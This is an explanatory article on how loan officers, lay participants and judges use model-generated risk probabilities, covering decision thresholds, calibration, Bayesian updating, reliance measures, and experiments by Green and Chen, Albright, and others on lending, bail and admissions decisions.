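# How people use AI probability forecasts in loan approval and similar decisions

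## How a repayment probability reaches a lending decision

Credit scoring uses statistical models to estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a loan. A lender enters an applicant's income, debts and payment history, and the model returns a repayment probability, the estimated chance that the applicant will repay on time. The default probability is one minus the repayment probability. Some lenders base the decision on the model's output alone. At others, a loan officer, underwriter or risk analyst sees the estimate in some form, reviews the application, and then approves or denies it.

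An accurate model does not guarantee accurate decisions under this arrangement, because officers can disregard a good estimate or follow a bad one. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments and examined lenders' records to study how people use these estimates. Their results are hard to interpret without knowing what the estimate refers to, how much of it the officer sees, and at what value a loan becomes worth making.

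### What the model predicts

A repayment model learns from past loans. Each record pairs what the lender knew at the time of the application with what happened later, and the lender must define a bad outcome in advance. One lender may count every loan that falls 90 days behind within two years, while another counts only loans it has to write off, so an 80% repayment probability means something different for each lender. The records also lack repayment outcomes for rejected applicants, because a lender observes repayment only on the loans it approved. Researchers call this problem selective labels.

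A repayment probability describes a group of borrowers. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, sells lenders scores on most of their likely customers. In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), a ruling on those scores, the Court of Justice of the EU described the assumption behind them that people who share certain characteristics with earlier borrowers will behave similarly. An estimate of 80% therefore means that about eighty of every hundred past borrowers with data like this applicant's repaid. It doesn't show whether this applicant will repay. Facts missing from the data, such as a pension that starts next year, don't affect the estimate.

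### What staff see

Experimenters often show participants the probability itself, as a percentage. Coarser displays are common outside the laboratory, and Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) give examples from outside lending in *Calibrated Coarsening*. US courts see a defendant's pretrial risk on a scale from 1 to 6, and one dental platform shows the risk of disease in three coloured bands. Dreyfuss and Hoong call such a display a coarsened signal, meaning a continuous estimate reduced to a few categories.

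Converting a repayment probability into a credit score in points usually keeps applicants in the same order, but a lender can't tell what probability a score of 700 represents without checking how often past borrowers with that score defaulted. The default rate for the same score can vary with the economy and the type of loan.

US mortgage underwriters commonly work with named categories. Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored company that buys home loans from lenders, runs a program called Desktop Underwriter, which gives lenders a recommendation on each applicant's file they submit. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* lists Approve/Eligible, Approve/Ineligible, Refer with Caution and Out of Scope. The word before the slash concerns credit risk, and the word after it concerns whether the loan meets Fannie Mae's other purchase rules. According to Fannie Mae's *Refer with Caution Recommendations* (2023),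 a file in that category has a higher risk of serious delinquency than an approved one, and more risk than the company accepts for loans that go through the program.

Fannie Mae chooses the cut-off, and an underwriter who sees only "Approve" cannot tell a file that barely passed from a very safe one. Under Fannie Mae's *Approve/Eligible Recommendations* (2015), loans with this recommendation can qualify for a limited waiver of certain guarantees that the lender otherwise gives about its underwriting. This gives the lender a reason to want the recommendation regardless of its accuracy. The program can also print red-flag messages, for instance when someone has resubmitted a file unusually often, which may point to manipulated data. Fannie Mae states that these messages do not change the recommendation, so the underwriter has to decide how much weight to give them.

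*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how German banks decide on consumer loans of up to about one million euros. It draws on a roundtable with 13 experts, followed by 13 interviews with 19 people. Ten of the interviewees worked for lenders, and the other nine came from organisations such as debt counselling services, the credit bureau SCHUFA and the financial regulator BaFin. In the process they describe, the bank combines its own data on the applicant with a credit bureau score, usually from SCHUFA, and the system shows front-desk staff a green, yellow or red light. Green means they should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow means the system has no clear recommendation, so the file goes to a risk analyst, who reviews it individually and can decide largely independently of the system.

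The bureau's probability is converted into the bank's own rating and then into a colour before employees see it. In between, according to the interviewees, banks ran rule-based programs, with if-then rules set by management, rather than machine learning. Employees who worked closely with the recommendations nevertheless called the system AI, while managers explained that it was not. Someone who is wrong about what kind of system produced a recommendation has poor grounds for deciding when to doubt it.

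Staff can also decide against the system's lights or bypass them. One adviser described a couple in which the man had taken a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment easily covered the gap, but the system's data showed him with no income. In another case, a bank employee manually processed a home loan for parents on parental leave. Staff's past experience could also hurt applicants. An adviser said credit departments turn away a sound customer because an earlier borrower from the same industry had defaulted.

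Züger and colleagues worked from interviews, not loan files, so their study cannot show how many applications turn yellow or whether borrowers repay the loans that analysts save from rejection. The interviewees may also have overstated how much people decide. A credit risk expert insisted that the individual makes the decision whatever the rating, but HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary of the same project, reports that front-desk staff have no authority to decide where the data are clear, apart from exceptional individual solutions. If so, people mostly exercise discretion over yellow files and exceptions, where the data are least informative about the applicant. How well analysts do with these applicants would be a poor guide to how well they would do with all applicants.

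Under European law, a credit score's legal treatment depends partly on how heavily the lender relies on it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits, with exceptions, decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. In case C-634/21, a woman whom a lender had refused a loan asked SCHUFA, the German credit agency, for her data. SCHUFA withheld the weighting of its criteria as a trade secret and replied that its clients make the decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, relying on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse in almost all cases. Such scoring is lawful only if a contract makes it necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The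 ruling still stands in December 2026. Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), applied it in June. On 21 October the German Federal Court of Justice set aside judgments on how much SCHUFA must explain, and ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported that a court in Dresden must hear the four cases again. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, criticises the new judgments for granting a detailed explanation only after a score has done harm, but notes that they ease the applicant's burden of proof, because courts presume that a score caused a refusal if the refusal closely followed the score's transmission. A new German provision on scoring, § 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, took effect on 20 November. The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 to permit automated decisions under certain conditions instead of prohibiting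 them with exceptions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, opposes the proposal, which has not changed Article 22.

### The decision threshold

A probability does not settle a loan application until someone adds the money at stake. Suppose that a repaid loan earns the lender g and that a default costs it l. Approving an applicant whose repayment probability is p brings, on average,

p × g − (1 − p) × l

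and denying brings zero. Approval is the better choice when p × g is larger than (1 − p) × l, which rearranges to

p > l / (g + l).

The decision threshold is the repayment probability at which a lender breaks even on average. It equals the loss from a default divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a repaid loan. If a good loan earns 1,000 and a bad one loses 5,000, the threshold is 5,000 / 6,000, or about 0.83. An applicant with an 80% chance of repaying is below it. Out of ten such applicants, eight would be expected to repay, earning the lender 8,000, and two to default, losing it 10,000. The lender would lose 2,000 overall, or 200 per loan. An officer who denies this applicant may therefore still trust the model's forecast completely.

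The threshold depends on the terms of the loan, not on the model. If the borrower pledges a car and the loss from default drops to 2,000, the threshold falls to 0.67 and the same 80% applicant brings an expected profit of 400. A higher interest rate also raises g and lowers the threshold, as long as it doesn't push more borrowers into default. A green light or an "Approve" doesn't show how the decision depends on these terms, because whoever set the category boundaries has already made assumptions about gains and losses.

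Many experiments replace these stakes with a simpler scheme that pays the same for either kind of correct decision. For example, Dreyfuss and Hoong paid loan specialists 10 cents for approving a loan that the borrower had repaid and 10 cents for denying one that ended in default. Approving then earns 10p cents on average and denying earns 10(1 − p), so the threshold is 50%. This makes results easy to score, since the best-paid decision is also the most accurate one, but it differs greatly from ordinary lending. With the stakes of the first example, a lender that approved a 60% applicant would expect to lose 1,400, yet in the experiment approval is the right answer. A professional who is as cautious in the experiment as a lender would be will deny applicants with repayment probabilities in the 60s and 70s, and will appear to ignore the model.

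### Calibration and ranking

The threshold rule works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match actual repayment rates. For example, among loans that a well-calibrated model puts at 80%, about 80% of borrowers repay. Calibration is separate from ranking. A model ranks well if borrowers who repay tend to receive higher estimates than borrowers who default. Researchers usually report this as the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen repaid loan has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen defaulted one.

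A model can have either ability without the other. For example, suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants. 500 are safer, with a true repayment rate of 95%, and 500 are riskier, with a rate of 75%. A repaid loan again earns 1,000 and a default loses 5,000, so the lender approves everyone whose estimated repayment probability is above 83%.

| Model | Estimate for the safer 500 | Estimate for the riskier 500 | Approvals | Expected result |
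|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: calibrated, no ranking | 85% | 85% | all 1,000 | +100,000 |
| B: ranks correctly, 15 points too low | 80% | 60% | none | 0 |
| C: calibrated, ranks correctly | 95% | 75% | the safer 500 | +350,000 |

Model A gives every applicant the overall average repayment rate. That figure is correct for the group as a whole, but it doesn't help a lender tell applicants apart. Model B separates the two groups as well as model C does, but a lender that takes model B's percentages literally rejects everyone.

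A bank with good records can correct for model B's miscalibration without changing the model. It checks how past loans at each estimate turned out, moves its cut-off to 70%, and earns the full 350,000. An officer who sees only "80%" for one applicant cannot make this correction. Accurate ranking can therefore be enough for a lender that sets categories from its own loss records, but a person who reads a percentage also needs it to be calibrated.

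Calibration holds only on average across everyone who receives a given estimate. A perfectly calibrated 80% group may include some applicants with a 95% chance of repaying and others with a 60% chance, with nothing in the model's data to distinguish them. A loan officer who can tell them apart can improve on the model's estimates.

### Combining the estimate with the officer's own evidence

The officer can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to adjust the repayment probability for additional evidence. The rule is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 2:1 mean two repayments for every default, or a 67% probability of repayment. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common it is among people who repay than among people who default. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The officer can repeat this for each piece of evidence, as long as each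 ratio reflects only what that piece adds to the earlier ones.

Suppose that applicants of a certain kind repay at odds of 2:1. One of them submits a tidy application showing stable employment. Such applications are twice as common among repayers as among defaulters, so the likelihood ratio is 2. The applicant's account history supplies another factor of 2. A model that uses both inputs gives odds of 2 × 2 × 2, or 8:1, which is a repayment probability of 89%. A loan officer then reads the same application, likes it, and raises the model's estimate. If the officer applies the full ratio, the odds double again to 16:1, or 94%, because the officer has counted the application twice. The officer should not raise the estimate for a good application that the model has already used.

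Double counting changes the decision only when it moves the estimate across the approval threshold. In odds, that threshold is l:g, the loss from a default relative to the gain from repayment. Suppose an applicant's true odds of repayment are 8:1 and double counting inflates them to 16:1. If a default loses 5,000 and repayment gains 1,000, the threshold is 5:1, and the officer approves the loan with either estimate. If a default loses 10,000, the threshold is 10:1. The lender should then deny the loan, because it expects to lose about 222 at the true odds, but the officer approves it using the inflated estimate.

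A loan officer should adjust the forecast after learning something relevant that the model didn't have. For example, an applicant whose forecast odds of repayment are 8 to 1, or about 89%, might mention a pension that the form had no field for. If, among applicants whose other data look the same, such a pension is three times as common in those who repay as in those who default, the odds should rise to 24 to 1, or 96%.

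Taking the midpoint of the two estimates is often wrong in the opposite direction. From the application alone, the officer would have put the applicant's odds of repaying at 4:1, or 80%. The midpoint between her 80% and the model's 89% is about 84%, which is too low because the model's figure already includes everything she knows. If the officer and the model instead both started from 2:1 and each reached 80% from separate evidence, the combined odds would be 8:1, or 89%, which is higher than either estimate. No fixed rule for weighting the two estimates covers both situations. The officer has to know what went into the model, and the German interviewees often lacked this kind of knowledge.

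The evidence is mixed on whether loan officers know anything relevant that the model doesn't include. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment, the specialists' reading of an application did not improve predictions of repayment beyond the AI's score. Dreyfuss and Hoong think this is increasingly common because some lenders' models use hundreds of variables, often more than any underwriter sees. Staff in the German interviews, however, described good borrowers whose circumstances fitted none of the boxes on application forms that had no free-text field. These staff had met the customers, while the specialists in the experiment read simplified versions of real applications, which left little room for facts from outside the file. The German stories are also memorable because they were exceptions. Neither result can safely be applied to all lending.

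### Measuring reliance

Reliance is how far a person's decision follows the model's output. Researchers have no agreed way to measure it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that they used a variety of measures, many of which cannot show whether following the model was a good idea.

The agreement rate, which eight of the 22 studies used, is the share of final decisions that match the model's recommendation. It can be high even when nobody has looked at the model. If an officer and a model each approve 90% of applicants independently, their decisions will still match on 82% of files. Eight studies reported the switch fraction, the share of cases in which people change their first decision after seeing the model's. The switch fraction excludes coincidental matches but does not measure whether the changes improved the decisions.

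Weight of advice applies the same idea to estimates. It is how far a person moves their estimate, divided by the gap between their first estimate and the model's. Someone who starts at 60%, sees the model's 80% and ends at 70% has moved 10 of a possible 20 points, a weight of 0.5. A person who ignores the model scores 0 and one who adopts its figure scores 1. The ratio is undefined when the first estimate equals the model's, and when the two are close, small changes in the final estimate shift it a lot. It therefore can't measure the correct move to 89% in the case above, where the officer's and model's estimates are both 80% on separate evidence. It also doesn't measure whether the decision changes. With a threshold of 83%, an officer who moves from 60% to 70% still rejects the applicant, while one who moves from 82% to 84% now approves her.

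Both the switch fraction and weight of advice also require the person to make a first judgement before seeing the model's advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments included this two-step procedure. In the German lending process, as Züger and colleagues describe it, front-desk staff do not write down their own view before the light appears. People who have just committed to an answer may treat advice differently from people who see the advice first.

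Other measures depend on the outcome. Over-reliance is following the model when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Thirteen studies in the review measured over-reliance and eight measured under-reliance. In lending, these measures reflect luck as well as judgement. An officer who approves a borrower with an 89% repayment probability has decided well if the threshold is 83%, but about one in nine such borrowers will default, and each default counts as over-reliance.

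Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that this way of counting can produce a contradiction. When people with AI help do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have followed the AI too seldom. Yet researchers who count errors in such experiments often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong recommendations, which suggests that people followed the AI too often. Guo and colleagues propose to look only at cases where the person's own judgement differs from the AI's, define reliance as the probability of following the AI in those cases, and measure mistakes by the loss they cause.

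One method compares the actual decision-maker with an ideal one who sees the case and both recommendations and chooses whichever has the better expected payoff. Suppose an officer and a model disagree on 100 applications, one of them is right each time, and each correct decision earns a point. The model is right on 80% of the 60 routine applications but only 30% of the 40 unusual ones. Always following the model earns 60 points, and always following the officer earns 40. The ideal decision-maker earns 76 by following the model on routine applications and the officer on unusual ones.

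Suppose the real officer follows the model on 40 routine files and 10 unusual ones. She earns 60 points, 16 below the ideal. If she had followed it on 50 routine files and no unusual ones, she would have earned 70. Six of the lost points come from following the model too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and ten come from following it on the wrong files, which they call discrimination loss (in the statistical sense, not unfair treatment). They divide both by 16, the gap between the ideal and the better fixed policy, to give 0.375 and 0.625. Urging this officer to trust the model more could recover at most six points, and the rest depends on her learning to recognise unusual files. Guo and colleagues applied the method to three well-known experiments and in each found losses that the original interpretation had not accounted for.

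This analysis requires a lot of data. The analyst must know the officer's unaided decision, the model's recommendation, the payoffs, and how often the officer and the model are each right on each kind of application. An experimenter can get this data by using old loans with known outcomes. But a bank has no repayment records for the applicants it rejected, and its files may not include a remark the applicant made in person that changed the officer's mind.

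## Risk scores shown to lay people judging borrowers and defendants

Two early experiments showed people risk estimates for both lending and pretrial release. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) tested whether a model's estimate helps members of the public predict who will default on a loan or break the terms of pretrial release. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) tested whether seeing such an estimate also changes how much weight people give to risk when they decide.

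The models in both studies used five or seven facts about each person, while some lenders' models use hundreds, and the experiments took place in 2019 and 2020, before chatbots came into common use. The accuracy figures are therefore a poor guide to how accurate a person would be with a current model's help. But the second study's distinction between a person's estimate of a risk and the weight they give that risk doesn't depend on the age of the model.

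### Six ways of presenting an estimate

For the 2019 experiment, Green and Chen built a lending model and a pretrial model. They trained the lending model on 206,913 loans that the online lender Lending Club had made in 2015. It estimated the probability of default from seven facts, including the applicant's income and credit score category and the loan's interest rate. They trained the pretrial model on the records of 47,141 felony defendants whom US courts had released before trial. It used age, type of offence and criminal history to estimate the chance that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. Neither model was strong, with an AUC of 0.71 for loans and 0.66 for defendants.

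They then took 300 past cases from each dataset. Lending Club had granted all the loans and courts had released all the defendants, so the outcome of every case was known. This avoided the problem of selective labels, but it meant that participants never judged the kind of applicant a lender turns away.

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. After checks for attention and comprehension, 732 people judged borrowers and 1,156 judged defendants. Each read 40 short profiles and estimated the risk from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The lending profiles contained the same seven facts that the model used. The pretrial profiles also included race and gender, which the model did not use. Because people judging borrowers had no facts that the model lacked, it was hard for them to do better than copying its estimate every time.

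Everyone received $2, plus a bonus of up to $2 that depended on accuracy. Each estimate earned five cents multiplied by a version of the Brier score:

score = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not. An estimate of 30% scores 0.91 if the borrower repays and 0.51 if the borrower defaults. Under this rule, people get the highest expected score by entering the risk they actually believe. For someone who thinks the risk is 30%, the expected score is 0.79 for entering 30% and 0.70 for entering 0%.

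Chance determined which of six conditions each participant worked under. The table gives the average scores, with the AI-only benchmark in the last row.

| Condition | What participants saw and did | Loans | Pretrial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | Estimated the risk without the model | 0.757 | 0.750 |
| Percentage | Saw the profile and the model's percentage | 0.802 | 0.774 |
| Pre-selected answer | As above, with the model's percentage already filled in | no significant difference from "Percentage" | no significant difference from "Percentage" |
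| Own estimate first | Gave an estimate, then saw the percentage and estimated again | 0.813 | 0.782 |
| Explanation | Saw the percentage and the facts that had pushed it up or down | no significant difference from "Percentage" | no significant difference from "Percentage" |
| Feedback | Saw the percentage and, after each estimate, the real outcome | 0.779 | 0.751 |
| Model alone | | 0.823 | 0.803 |

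### Accuracy against the model alone

Seeing the model's percentage improved people's estimates, but no group matched the model. Green and Chen report the improvement as a share of the gap between unaided participants and the model. Participants who saw only the percentage closed 68% of that gap for loans and 46% for defendants. Those who gave their own estimate before seeing the model's did best, closing 82% for loans and 60% for defendants.

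Estimating first had a small advantage, about 0.01 on the scoring scale in each setting. The p-values were 0.019 for loans and 0.041 for defendants. This is modest evidence because the experiment compared several alternatives with the plain percentage, although the effect was in the same direction in both settings.

The first estimates in that condition, which participants gave before seeing the model's figure for the case, were more surprising. For loans, they scored an average of 0.799, almost as good as the 0.802 of people who could see the figure. They improved sharply after the first loan. Green and Chen infer that seeing the model's estimates for some cases trained people to judge others.

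Much of what people learned may have been how common default is. Of the 300 borrowers, 26% defaulted. A participant who entered 30% for every borrower without reading any profiles would have averaged about 0.806, slightly more than participants who saw the percentage. For defendants, entering 30% for everyone would have averaged about 0.781, compared with 0.774 for participants who saw the percentage. Unaided participants scored well below both figures, so they could gain a lot by correcting their general pessimism or optimism. Closing two thirds of the gap to the model therefore doesn't show that they became much better at telling good borrowers from bad ones.

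Participants had little financial reason to try harder. At these scores, those working unaided earned an average bonus of about $1.51 for judging 40 borrowers, and copying the model would have earned them about $1.65.

Feedback made estimates worse. In the pretrial setting, participants who learned each outcome did no better than people who never saw the model. On the first defendant, 42.9% of them gave the same answer as the model. Over the next 39 defendants, that share averaged 26.4%, because answers moved towards 0% and 100%. For loans, answers of 0% became 2.8 times as common after the first case. Many participants seem to have started answering as if they had to predict a yes or a no, since every outcome was one or the other. After a borrower repays, 0% looks like the right answer, but giving it for every borrower whose risk is really 30% loses points overall. Immediate feedback is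 also unrealistic, since a lender waits months or years to learn whether a borrower repays. Later experiments have tested other forms of feedback.

### Whether people could tell how accurate they and the model were

At the end, participants rated their confidence in their own answers and the accuracy of the model, each from 1 to 5. More confident participants did not score higher under any condition, and they scored lower when judging loans with a pre-selected answer or after giving their own estimate first. Participants also did not rate the model more highly when it had done well on their 40 cases, and they rated it lower in three of the ten combinations of condition and setting.

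Green and Chen also checked whether people followed the model more closely on the cases where it was more accurate. They used a measure close to weight of advice, with the average estimate of unaided participants as the starting point, or the participant's own first answer for people who estimated first. Only participants who saw explanations in the loan setting did so. In the pretrial setting, three groups followed the model less closely when it was more accurate.

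These results are less damning than they sound. Everyone saw the same model, and its accuracy differed between participants only because they drew different cases. Except in the feedback condition, participants never learned who had defaulted, so they couldn't know whether the model happened to do well on the 40 cases they saw. The test on single cases also mixes luck with judgement, as counts of over-reliance do.

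Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) generalize this kind of objection in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. They argue that experimenters can call people's decisions flawed only if participants had enough information to work out the best response. They found that only 10 of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew such conclusions met this standard in at least one condition. By this standard, the feedback condition is the fairest test in the 2019 experiment, because its participants could compare estimates with outcomes. They couldn't judge accuracy either, but they had only 40 yes-or-no outcomes to learn from.

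### Differences by race

The Lending Club data did not include race, so the 2019 experiment could not test for racial differences in lending decisions. In the pretrial setting, Green and Chen examined defendants whom the model rated as riskier than unaided participants did. People who saw the plain percentage moved half of the way towards the model's higher figure when the defendant was black, but only 12% of the way when the defendant was white. Under every condition, participants' final estimates were on average higher than the model's for black defendants and lower for white ones. The difference was 2.3 percentage points with the plain percentage, 4.1 with feedback and 0.6 when people estimated first.

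Asking for an estimate first therefore seems to help, but the first comparison overstates the benefit. Green and Chen measured how far participants who estimated first moved from their own initial answers, which excluded any racial difference already present in those answers. The drop from 2.3 points to 0.6 does not have this problem.

These comparisons are also limited because they use averages for black and white defendants, whose records differed. In the experiment's sample, 30.3% of the black defendants had previously missed a court date, against 13.9% of the white ones. When Green and Chen analysed unaided estimates in their second study, with different participants, a missed court date raised the estimated risk by about 28 points, while race made almost no difference once they held the other facts constant. Some of the 2019 gap may therefore reflect how people treat a criminal record,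 though black defendants still faced higher estimates relative to the model.

### The estimate of a risk and the weight it carries

The 2019 participants only estimated risks, but a loan officer or judge also has to make a decision. A loan officer estimates how likely the applicant is to default and then weighs this risk against the reasons to grant the loan. Green and Chen suspected that a risk score changes both steps, while supporters of risk scores in government commonly assume that it improves the estimate without affecting how the risk is weighed.

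Suppose someone applies for a government loan to repair a leaking roof. From the file, an official estimates a 30% chance that the applicant will default and a 70% chance that she will repay. The official values a repaid loan at 1,000, including the benefit to the family and the neighbourhood, and a default at a loss of 2,000. The official approves the loan because the repayment probability is above the decision threshold of 2,000 / 3,000, or 67%.

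Suppose the official also sees a model's estimate, and it is 30% as well. The official's estimate of her risk doesn't change. But seeing a default probability brings default more readily to mind, and the official begins to treat a default as a loss of 3,000. The threshold rises to 3,000 / 4,000, or 75%, so the official rejects the same applicant. The official has in effect adopted a stricter lending policy, even though the model corrected no mistake and supplied no new fact about her.

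If people who see a risk score reject more applicants, they may think the applicants are riskier, or they may be less willing to accept the same risk. Their decisions alone don't show which. Green and Chen note this ambiguity in two earlier experiments, one with 83 law students and one with 340 judges, in which a risk score changed simulated sentences.

### How the 2021 study separated the two

In the 2021 study, 1,100 Mechanical Turk workers judged loans and 1,040 judged defendants. The loan group played officials deciding on home-improvement loans, which the US government offers to low-income people who can't get affordable bank loans. They learned from a tutorial that officials must consider fairness and economic development as well as the risk of default. The pretrial tutorial also covered considerations other than risk.

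Green and Chen showed the model's percentage, without a recommendation, to only half of the participants. In each half, about a quarter of the people estimated the risk for 40 cases, and the rest decided in 30 cases whether to approve a loan or whether to release a defendant.

Green and Chen asked some people to estimate risk and others to make decisions. They used the average estimate for each case as the "perceived risk" for the people who decided. Each average came from about 18 people who had seen the same case with the same display. Green and Chen did not ask everyone for both an estimate and a decision because the question about risk would itself have made people think about risk, even without a score, and so hidden the effect the study was looking for.

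The last step was to fit a curve relating perceived risk to the chance of a rejection or detention, allowing the curve to differ according to whether participants saw the score. If a score changes only people's estimates, a case with a given perceived risk should have the same chance of rejection with or without it. The fitted curves came apart:

| Perceived risk | Loan rejection, no score | Loan rejection, score shown | Detention, no score | Detention, score shown |
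|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 6.0% | 10.6% | 4.7% |
| 30% | 8.7% | 18.8% | 28.1% | 21.8% |
| 60% | 36.3% | 61.6% | 70.2% | 78.8% |

The 30% row applies to the applicant with the leaking roof. Her chance of rejection more than doubles between the columns, although her perceived risk is the same in both.

**Government home-improvement loans.** People who estimated risk without the score put the average default probability at 38.5%. With the score, they put it at 24.3%, and their estimates were more accurate. The lower estimates should have led to many more approvals, but the rejection rate went from 22.1% to 23.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. Green and Chen conclude that participants had become more averse to risk at every risk level. To measure the effect, they applied their fitted equations to 4,231 other loans. A score that changed only the estimates would have lowered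 the rejection rate from 22.2% to 14.9%. When they also included the greater weight participants gave to risk, the rate was 23.2%. The difference of 8.3 percentage points is their estimate of the aid lost because of that greater weight.

**Pretrial release.** Seeing the score barely changed participants' average risk estimate, which fell from 40.6% to 38.9%, and the detention rate fell from 44.5% to 42.1%. The main effect was that decisions depended more on perceived risk, with participants becoming more lenient towards low-risk defendants and harsher towards high-risk ones. In a simulation with 4,375 other defendants, this shift reduced detention by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and 3.0 points for black defendants, widening the gap between the groups from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

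Participants did not seem to notice any of this. Afterwards, people who had decided on loans were asked to divide 100 points among four considerations. Those who had seen the score gave the likelihood of repayment about 39 points, compared with about 41 from those who hadn't.

### How far the inference holds

The participants had no training in lending, received $3 whatever they decided, and didn't have to answer to a manager for bad loans. The borrowers were also unlike the people such a programme serves. Their records came from Lending Club, and the average income in the full dataset was about $95,000. Green and Chen acknowledge that their results don't directly describe experts. They argue that judges and financial professionals have shown many of the same biases as lay people in other experiments, which makes similar behaviour plausible but doesn't demonstrate it.

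A deeper problem is that perceived risk was measured in different participants from those who made the decisions. Only those who estimated risk could earn a bonus, up to $1 for accuracy, so the two groups had different reasons to study the score. They may also have used it differently. Entering a percentage requires some idea of how common default is, which a participant can get from the score, whereas rejecting the worst few applicants only requires knowing how they compare. Someone who thinks roughly one applicant in five should fail could use the score to choose which one and still reject one in five.

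That would produce the loan result without any change in people's aversion to risk. Their estimates would fall by 14 points because they had learned the general level of default, but they would reject just as many loans, which would appear in the fitted curve as greater risk aversion. In the fitted equation, the drop in estimates and the apparent rise in risk aversion cancel almost exactly, so a 24.3% risk with the score shown leads to about the same chance of rejection as a 38.5% risk without it. This could be a coincidence, but it is also what one would expect if showing the score had no effect on the overall number of rejections.

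Green and Chen rejected the possibility that the two groups perceived risk differently. They point out that the score lowered the perceived risk of 92.3% of applicants, yet only 52.0% of those applicants had a lower rejection rate when participants saw the score. They thought it implausible that the score had lowered one group's estimates and raised the other's for so many people. But each applicant's rejection rate came from only about 40 decisions with the score and 40 without. With samples that small, roughly half of the rates would rise by chance even if the score had no effect on decisions. Participants did respond to the score somewhat, since the applicants whose perceived risk fell most tended to do better in the decisions too. The evidence fits a partial response to the score about as well as it fits a change in weights.

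This objection applies less to the pretrial result, because the average estimate hardly changed, but that result has another weakness. Without a score, people may disagree widely about a defendant's risk, in which case the group's average poorly reflects what any one participant believed. Showing everyone the same score would bring their estimates closer together. Decisions would then follow the average more closely, and the curve would steepen, even if everyone weighed risk as before. Green and Chen address a related idea, that the score made people more confident in their estimates, and report no difference in stated confidence. They add that greater confidence would have the same practical effect, because more decisions would still depend on risk.

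Despite all of these objections, the finding still holds that much better estimates of default risk did not lead to more approvals. This doesn't establish that the decisions were worse, because the participants had no agreed way to weigh the harm of a default against the benefit of a repaired roof. By the standard of Hullman and colleagues, an experimenter who doesn't specify that trade-off can show that a display changed decisions but not that it made them bad.

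### Later evidence on what a display does to decisions

Testing loan officers instead of online workers would still leave open whether a display changes how much weight people give to each factor. Every display draws attention to something, such as a default probability, a coloured light or an expected profit, and professionals may respond to that emphasis as well as to the information. Doubts about the 2021 experiment are a reason to look for this effect elsewhere.

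The closest later evidence comes from real bail judges. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a policy change in Kentucky in June 2011. Judges could already see each defendant's risk level, and the new policy added a recommendation not to demand money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation stayed the same. Albright compared cases just below the cut-off for high risk with cases just above it, before and after the change. The policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had not been doing, so part of the effect could have come from the prediction itself. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation increased decisions without money bail by 30–40% among cases near the cut-off.

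So a display can change professionals' decisions without improving the prediction behind it. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging for the judge, because some of the blame for a bad outcome falls on whoever designed the recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, had already proposed a similar theory, in which people feel a loss more keenly when it results from going against advice.

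The Kentucky result supports the general point more than the specific claim about loans. The judges received advice about what to do, which made them more lenient, while the online participants saw only a number.

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, comes closer to the pretrial half of the 2021 study. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed hearings at which a judge either did or did not receive a risk assessment with a recommendation. The judge imposed cash bail in just over 25% of cases either way, but in somewhat different cases. Where the system recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it 52% of the time with the assessment and 43% without it. Where the system recommended release without payment, the figures were 11% and 15%. The online participants had also been harsher at high risk and milder at low risk. However,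 the trial did not record the judge's own estimates, so the judge may simply have changed them. The rate of wrong decisions did not improve.

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested professional loan specialists, but the rule for paying participants fixed in advance how much a default should count. In college admissions, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that a more favourable score barely changed officers' decisions. Every officer in that experiment saw some kind of score, so it tests only the effect of changing the score.

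## A field experiment in college admissions: the same applicant with a different prediction

Hansol Lee, AJ Alvero, René Kizilcec and Thorsten Joachims ran an experiment at a highly selective US university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle, reported in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* They used two models that were about equally accurate but often scored the same applicant differently. For each of 19,545 applications, admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random. If the scores influenced the officers, they should have admitted applicants more often when they saw the better of the two scores. They did so slightly more often, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

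### Why equally accurate models disagree

Accuracy is an average over many people, so two models can be equally accurate while being wrong about different people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example with 100 people in four groups of 25, where any simple model misclassifies at least one group. Four models can each misclassify a different group. Each model is then right about 75 people, but any two give different predictions for 50.

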